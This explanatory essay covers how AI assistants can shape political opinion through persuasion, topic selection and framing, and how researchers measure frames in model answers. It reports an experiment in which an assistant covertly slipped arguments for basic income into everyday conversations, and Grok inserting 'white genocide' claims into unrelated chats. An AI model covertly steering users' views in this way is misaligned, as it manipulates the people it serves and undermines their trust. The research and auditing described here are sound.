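One reason was a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. The share rose to 60% over the last three weeks. The researchers had to influence what users thought about before the assistant could argue with them, so agenda-setting was a step toward persuasion.

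Rarity does not fully explain why the hidden arguments persuaded people less than the open conversation did. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden arguments moved the people they reached by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the open conversation. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

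Users of the slanted assistant were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that slanted its assistant more heavily would risk losing customers. In May 2025, people very quickly noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

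These results apply to an assistant that has to bring up the subject itself. A smaller test in the same project comes closer to a user getting a one-sided answer to a question. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account of its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

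If that effect faded at a steady rate, about 84% of it remained from one week to the next. By the formula used earlier for repeated summaries, weekly conversations with the same slant would eventually add up to about six times the effect of one. However, few people ask about the same subject every week, and the weekly surveys on basic income showed no sign of a build-up.

### Why did chatbot research look harmless?

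Luettgau and colleagues found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from web search, and that instructions to persuade or flatter made no difference. The contrast with the persuasion experiments is smaller than it looks, because the tasks were different:

| | What participants did | What the model had to do | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Discussed an election | Argue for one candidate | Preference between candidates |
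| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Discussed a policy | Argue for one position | Agreement with the policy |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Researched political topics | Answer normally, persuade or flatter | Belief in true and false statements |
| Velez and colleagues | Used an assistant for everyday tasks | Argue when the subject fitted | Support for basic income |

People looking for facts ask different questions from people in a debate, and learning facts need not change a political opinion. The study may also have missed some persuasion, because Luettgau and colleagues told the persuasive model to support a randomly chosen side, and their main comparison combined both sides. If the model made half of the participants more favourable to immigration and the other half less favourable, the average could stay the same. The comparison could also miss the effects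 of flattery, which would push people with opposite views in opposite directions.

Their result is still good evidence that ordinary research with a chatbot does not generally leave people misinformed, but it is weaker evidence that a slanted chatbot cannot influence them. In the same team's survey of British voters, 47% of those who had used chatbots for political information said it had influenced their perspective, although 62% considered chatbots politically neutral.

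### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints* reports that a version from early 2025 forbids them to push users, openly or subtly, toward any agenda of the model's own. That version also covers agenda-cutting, since it forbids avoiding topics in a way that would shut some viewpoints out of public life if repeated at scale. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda".

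OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. But operators and users can override most of the spec's guidelines within limits, so an assistant's neutrality can depend on who deploys it.

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic wrote that answers on political topics should help users reach their own conclusions "rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint". It trains its model Claude to treat different political views with equal depth, engagement and rigour.

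Both companies test for this. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, and has a language model grade the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the company tried GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

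Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI wrote about 500 questions to test ChatGPT, covering each topic from five political angles. The test checks whether ChatGPT expresses its own opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic from one side. Of these three, one-sided coverage is the closest to emphasis. The article objects that OpenAI never defines bias.

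The companies also have a commercial reason to appear neutral. In July 2025, the Trump administration barred what it called "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" in the systems the government buys.

### Does Cohen's limit still hold?

In the persuasion experiments, chatbots often succeeded in telling people what to think, so the technology can go beyond the old limit. In ordinary use, however, Velez and colleagues found that opportunities to persuade were scarce, even after they had tried to create more. News organizations already argue openly for conclusions in editorials, but an advocate that can answer each reader's objections with dozens of claims seems to be new.

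The limit also probably never fully held. Cohen's remark allowed for exceptions. Emphasis can move a resident from mild opposition to mild support without changing any belief about the cameras, so influence over what people think about can become influence over what they think. Shu, Karell and colleagues had GPT-4o write histories with liberal instructions, which moved opinions by 0.28 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia. That is not much less than the 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The subjects and comparison groups differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to think that open argument is far stronger than selection.

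Selection could also become the main channel again if developers train assistants not to state opinions. This probably describes current assistants best, but there are exceptions. When Miyazaki and Hall asked for voting advice in Japan in early 2026, most of the models named a party even for voters who had given no policy opinion. Neutral training may also make selection harder to notice. An assistant that declines to say whether the town should install cameras can still give four sentences on burglary and one on privacy, and the user has less reason to be suspicious of it.

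How much an assistant influences people through its conclusions, and through its selection of what to mention, depends on how often they encounter each. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Out of every 10,000 conversations, about 575 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 51 concerned elections or voting, and one asked for a voting recommendation. If the answers in all 575 were slanted, and each had only a hundredth of the effect of a voting recommendation, together they would have almost six times the influence of the one recommendation. This exaggerates the difference, because people also ask for verdicts on policies and slants on different subjects may push people in different directions. But even if far fewer answers were slanted, selection could influence users more in total than voting recommendations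 do.

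## How can the frames in assistant answers be measured?

Researchers can measure frames by asking an assistant the same questions many times, sorting the answers by what they stress, and comparing the results with another assistant's. Sorting is the hardest step, because careful readers often disagree about how a text frames its subject. A reliable measurement can show that two assistants frame an issue differently, but not which is neutral, whether the difference affects users, or what caused it.

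### Choosing questions and collecting answers

To compare how two assistants explain high housing costs, a researcher could ask "Why are homes so expensive?", which lets each assistant choose the cause. Asking "Is migration pushing up house prices?" would mostly measure how the assistant responds to the user's framing, because the question already names a cause.

Smaller changes of wording can matter too. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models and found that high accuracy on each version of a question did not guarantee consistent answers across versions, even though the facts were the same. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) varied the wording systematically by filling matched positive and negative templates with treatments and conditions from 368 medical reviews, which produced 11,776 questions.

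Assistants' word choices are partly random, so the researcher also has to ask each question many times, each in a new conversation. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, which makes results easier to reproduce but hides how much answers vary. An assistant that normally gives a housing shortage as the cause in 55% of answers and migration in 45% might give the shortage every time at temperature zero.

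### Entman's four functions of a frame

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient in a text. He listed four things a frame can do, which two explanations of housing costs might do like this:

| Function | Supply frame | Migration frame |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | The town has too few homes | Too many people want the town's homes |
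| Diagnose the cause | Planning rules limit building | New arrivals have raised demand |
| Make a moral judgment | Owners gain at the expense of the young | Existing residents should come first |
| Suggest a remedy | Allow more building | Admit fewer people |

It is safer to code each of these functions separately, because one sentence can serve several of them and a frame need not include all four. If an answer names migration as the cause but recommends more building, a coder who could only label the whole answer "migration" would not record the recommendation.

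Entman also criticized researchers who count positive and negative statements as if they all mattered equally. A cause that fills the first paragraph of an answer probably matters more than one mentioned in a closing clause. Researchers therefore need a rule for handling these differences, such as recording the cause that each answer presents as the main one.

### General categories and particular issues

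To compare framing across issues, researchers need categories that fit all of them. For *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues had students label thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage with 15 such categories. The categories include economics, morality, fairness and equality, crime and punishment, health and safety, cultural identity, public opinion and "other".

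These categories can be too broad for a particular issue. A coder could reasonably file supply, interest rates and migration under economics, so two assistants that blamed different causes would both score 100% economic. The categories also don't record which side a text takes, since "immigrants add to the economy" and "immigrants cost the economy" are both economic.

Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, instead developed seven frames specifically for American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. One was about failures by public health authorities, and another was about how strongly the authorities should respond. Both would probably fall under health and safety in the general categories. But frames made for mpox cannot be used to compare mpox with housing, and researchers who write their own list may find the frames they expected. Coding answers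 both ways would reduce these problems but take more work.

### Agreement beyond chance

Card and colleagues had two students label the same 2006 *Denver Post* editorial about immigration. The students agreed exactly on which passages were economic, but one labelled the opening paragraph as policy and the other as public opinion. Card and colleagues consider some of this disagreement informative, because readers also interpret texts differently.

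If coders disagree too often, though, nobody else can reproduce the results. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor test. In Kunjar and colleagues' test articles, each frame was present 20% of the time on average, so a coder who always answered "absent" would have been right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the coder who always answers "absent" gets 0.

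When a frame is rare, kappa is much lower than the percentage of answers on which coders agree. Suppose two people code 100 answers and each finds a migration frame in ten, but only five of those answers are the same. They agree on 90 answers (five with the frame and 85 without), but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, which is only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two coders.

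### Software as a coder

Researchers can measure frames with three main kinds of software. Topic models group texts whose words tend to occur together, without needing a list of frames. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Language models can follow a written codebook with no further training.

Kunjar and colleagues tried all three. Their topic model's groups overlapped with four of the seven frames that the human coders had found, but it described them only with lists of keywords. A language model proposed 11 frames in readable prose, which aligned well with five of the seven. The researchers then tested how well software could detect the seven frames in 100 articles:

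| Coder | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, before discussing their differences | 86% | 0.57 |
| The same people, after discussion | 95% | 0.84 |
| Naïve Bayes, a simple trained classifier | 83% | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa, a more advanced trained classifier | 86% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 |

Naïve Bayes had a higher percentage than Llama but a much lower kappa, so percentages alone would have put them in the wrong order. Claude did best of the software, although its kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.95 across frames. These results are rough because some frames appeared in only about ten of the 100 articles. Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

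More recent models seem to code texts about as well as a person working alone. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the students, which suggests that ambiguity in the texts or codebooks caused much of the disagreement.

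The two studies are compatible. Kunjar and colleagues' coders discussed hard cases, which put them well ahead of Claude, while Nakamura and colleagues' students did not. Nakamura and colleagues also used simpler tasks, with one yes-or-no question per text. They recommend having several models code the same texts and sending people the texts on which the models disagree.

### When one model judges another

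Using a language model to code assistants' answers is circular if it shares the flaws it is supposed to detect. A model that treats housing supply as the obvious explanation might code an answer about supply as having no particular frame. Using several models doesn't solve this if they all learned the same assumption.

A model might also judge its own answers differently from another model's. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that information about a text's source can bias a model's evaluation of it. Researchers should therefore remove the assistants' names from the answers before a model codes them, though the model may still recognize its own style.

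Coding errors that occur at the same rate for both assistants usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose one assistant blames migration in 20% of its answers and the other in 40%. If the coder correctly flags 90% of these answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the measured shares are 26% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Errors that affect one assistant more than the other are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. To check for them, people need to code a sample of answers from each assistant.

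### The distance between two assistants

Suppose the researcher has coded the main cause in each answer about housing costs:

| | Supply | Interest rates | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Assistant B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The total variation distance summarizes the difference in one number:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares of A's and B's answers that give cause $i$. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, on a scale from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap, so 20 of every 100 answers from A would have to switch causes to match B's shares.

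The distance does not show the direction of the difference, so researchers should publish the shares as well. An assistant that blamed supply in 70% of its answers, interest rates in 30% and migration in none would also be at a distance of 0.2 from A.

### Chance and wording

Random variation alone makes the measured distance larger than zero. If the researcher collected two sets of 20 answers from assistant A, they would differ by about 0.17 on average. With 100 answers in each set, the average would be about 0.08. A distance of 0.2 between A and B is therefore weak evidence of a real difference with 20 answers from each, because by a standard test, identical assistants would differ at least this much about three times in ten. With 100 answers from each, they would do so about three times in a thousand.

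More answers to the same question do not remove the effect of its wording. Suppose A's supply share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the researcher uses $k$ wordings and collects $m$ answers to each, the typical error in A's average share is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{km}}$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the 15 points of variation between wordings, and $\sigma_a$ is the random variation between answers to the same wording, about 48 points for a cause that half of the answers give. With 100 answers to one wording, the typical error is about 16 points. Spreading the same 100 answers over ten wordings cuts it to 7, and using a different wording for each answer cuts it to 5. Using the same wordings for both assistants also helps, because any effect a wording has on both assistants cancels out of the comparison.

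### 16 million answers from the 2024 US election

Researchers at MIT and other universities applied several of these principles in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They put 573 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They asked each question in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". Kulp puts the total at more than 16 million answers.

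Some of the questions, such as why health care mattered as an issue before 2024, had answers that the campaign should not have affected. If those answers changed, a model update was a more likely cause than the news. The researchers found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts. Some matched updates the companies had announced, and others had no known explanation. Every model's answers changed to some degree when the user mentioned personal characteristics.

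For the main analysis of changes over time, software converted each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers measured the distance between these sets of numbers. They did not code frames, so this analysis can show that an answer about migration changed, but not whether it moved from economics to crime. The researchers also set the temperature at or near zero, asked for answers of no more than 100 words, and mostly used the companies' programming interfaces instead of the public chatbots. The models are no longer available, but the researchers published the answers, so others could still code the frames.

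### The Washington Post's short answers

In 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The figures come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*:

| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
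|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | one answer | the rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The percentages all look like fractions of 30, so the gap between Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% may be a single answer.

AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* describes a test that limited answers to 30 words. That is room for one or two arguments, so the test mainly measures which arguments a model includes when it can't include many. A length limit can also make answers more one-sided without any change in the model's leaning. Suppose 60% of the arguments a model might use lean left, and each is selected independently. If an answer contains one argument, 60% of answers will be entirely left-leaning. With two arguments the figure is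 36%, and with five it is about 8%.

The 30-word limit did not force models to take one side, since Gemini usually covered both. Models may differ partly because some treat a question as a request for a verdict and others as a request for a summary of the debate. A longer answer from GPT-5.5 might well include both sides, though it could still give one more space.

Sorting answers into left and right also loses the frame. An answer that opposes the death penalty because courts convict innocent people counts the same as one that opposes it because of the cost. The political lean measured can also depend on the test. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports an audit by Forum AI in which Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right. In the *Post*'s test, however, Grok's answers contained only left-leaning arguments slightly more often than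 only right-leaning ones.

### Audits that code frames

Many audits record only a model's positions. In a Danish study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), for example, models had to take positions on statements from tests that match voters with candidates. This method does not show which considerations a model stresses.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, came closer to measuring frames. They compared models' feedback on 558 sets of proposed US federal regulations with comments on the same proposals from the public, companies, unions and other groups. They coded both specific claims and ways of arguing, such as appealing to what a law was meant to achieve. Between 72% and 82% of the ways of arguing in a model's comments matched one in at least one human comment on the same proposal, but only 18% to 33% of the models' specific claims matched a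 human claim. The models used only 47% to 60% of the ways of arguing found in the human comments.

The kinds of argument differed in ways that a left-right scale would miss:

| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Normative (about what is right) | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| From experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The total variation distance is at least 0.45, because the 45-point gap in procedural claims must be offset by an equal shortfall across other kinds of argument. An official who used the model to anticipate public reaction would read much more about procedure, and less about right and wrong, than the public's comments contain.

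The audit has the circularity problem, because Llama 3.3 70B judged whether ways of arguing matched and was also one of the models tested. It does not seem to have favoured itself, since by its own judgments 73% of its ways of arguing matched a human one, compared with 82% for GPT-5. People also checked 50 labels from each of 11 steps in the analysis and found 95% of them accurate. A blind spot shared by all the models would be harder to find. The models were commenting on regulations, so they may frame ordinary answers differently.

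Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, measured other features of how an answer addresses its reader. They scored three open models' answers to questions about culture on features such as whether the model wrote as an insider, generalized about people or sounded human. Answers written as an insider tended to sound more human. These features could affect how much users trust an answer, but they don't show which explanation of a problem the answer stresses.

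### Which assistant is neutral?

The distance of 0.2 between the housing assistants does not show that either is biased. Suppose experts estimated that supply accounts for 60% of the rise in housing costs, interest rates for 30% and migration for 10%. Assistant A would be 0.1 from the experts and B 0.3. If a survey found that the public attributed 25% of the rise to supply, 25% to interest rates and 50% to migration, A would be 0.3 from the public and B 0.1.

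For a question about causes, good expert estimates are the better standard, though they may not exist or may vary from town to town. A moral question may have no such standard. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Those answers differ from public opinion, but majority support doesn't determine which arguments deserve the most space. Public opinion also depends partly on framing. Entman imagines a policy that wins 40%, 50% or 60% approval depending on the frame, and argues that finding the public's "real" opinion would require agreement on which frame was fairest.

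The distance also does not show that users will blame different causes. Entman warns that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence readers. Readers can notice an idea mentioned only once if it fits what they already believe, and can miss one that the text stresses.

### Finding the cause of a slant

The answers alone also cannot show why B blames migration more often. As Camargo proved, B could even be the same model as A, with software adjusting its word probabilities. The general formula for such an adjustment is:

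$$Q(w) \propto P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the original probability of a word, $Q(w)$ is the new one, $s(w)$ is a score the operator gives the word, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the adjustment. An operator who wants a particular $Q$ can set $\lambda s(w)$ to the logarithm of $Q(w)/P(w)$. This works as long as the original model gives every desired word a nonzero probability.

The same calculation works for whole explanations. Multiplying A's shares for supply, interest rates and migration by 0.6, 1 and 2 respectively gives B's shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. Collecting more answers would confirm those shares but would not show why they occur.

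In the *Post*'s results, Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights, in line with Elon Musk's public views. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened, which is plausible, but training data or material found through search could produce the same answer.

Researchers can narrow down the cause if they can change part of the system. They can turn off web search, as Miyazaki and Hall did in Japan, or run an open model without the operator's instructions. Camargo proposes that companies provide cryptographic proof of which model, settings and software produced an answer, so that an auditor could check whether the company had used the system it declared. This proof would not establish intent, because even an instruction to keep answers short could raise migration's share without anyone intending it.
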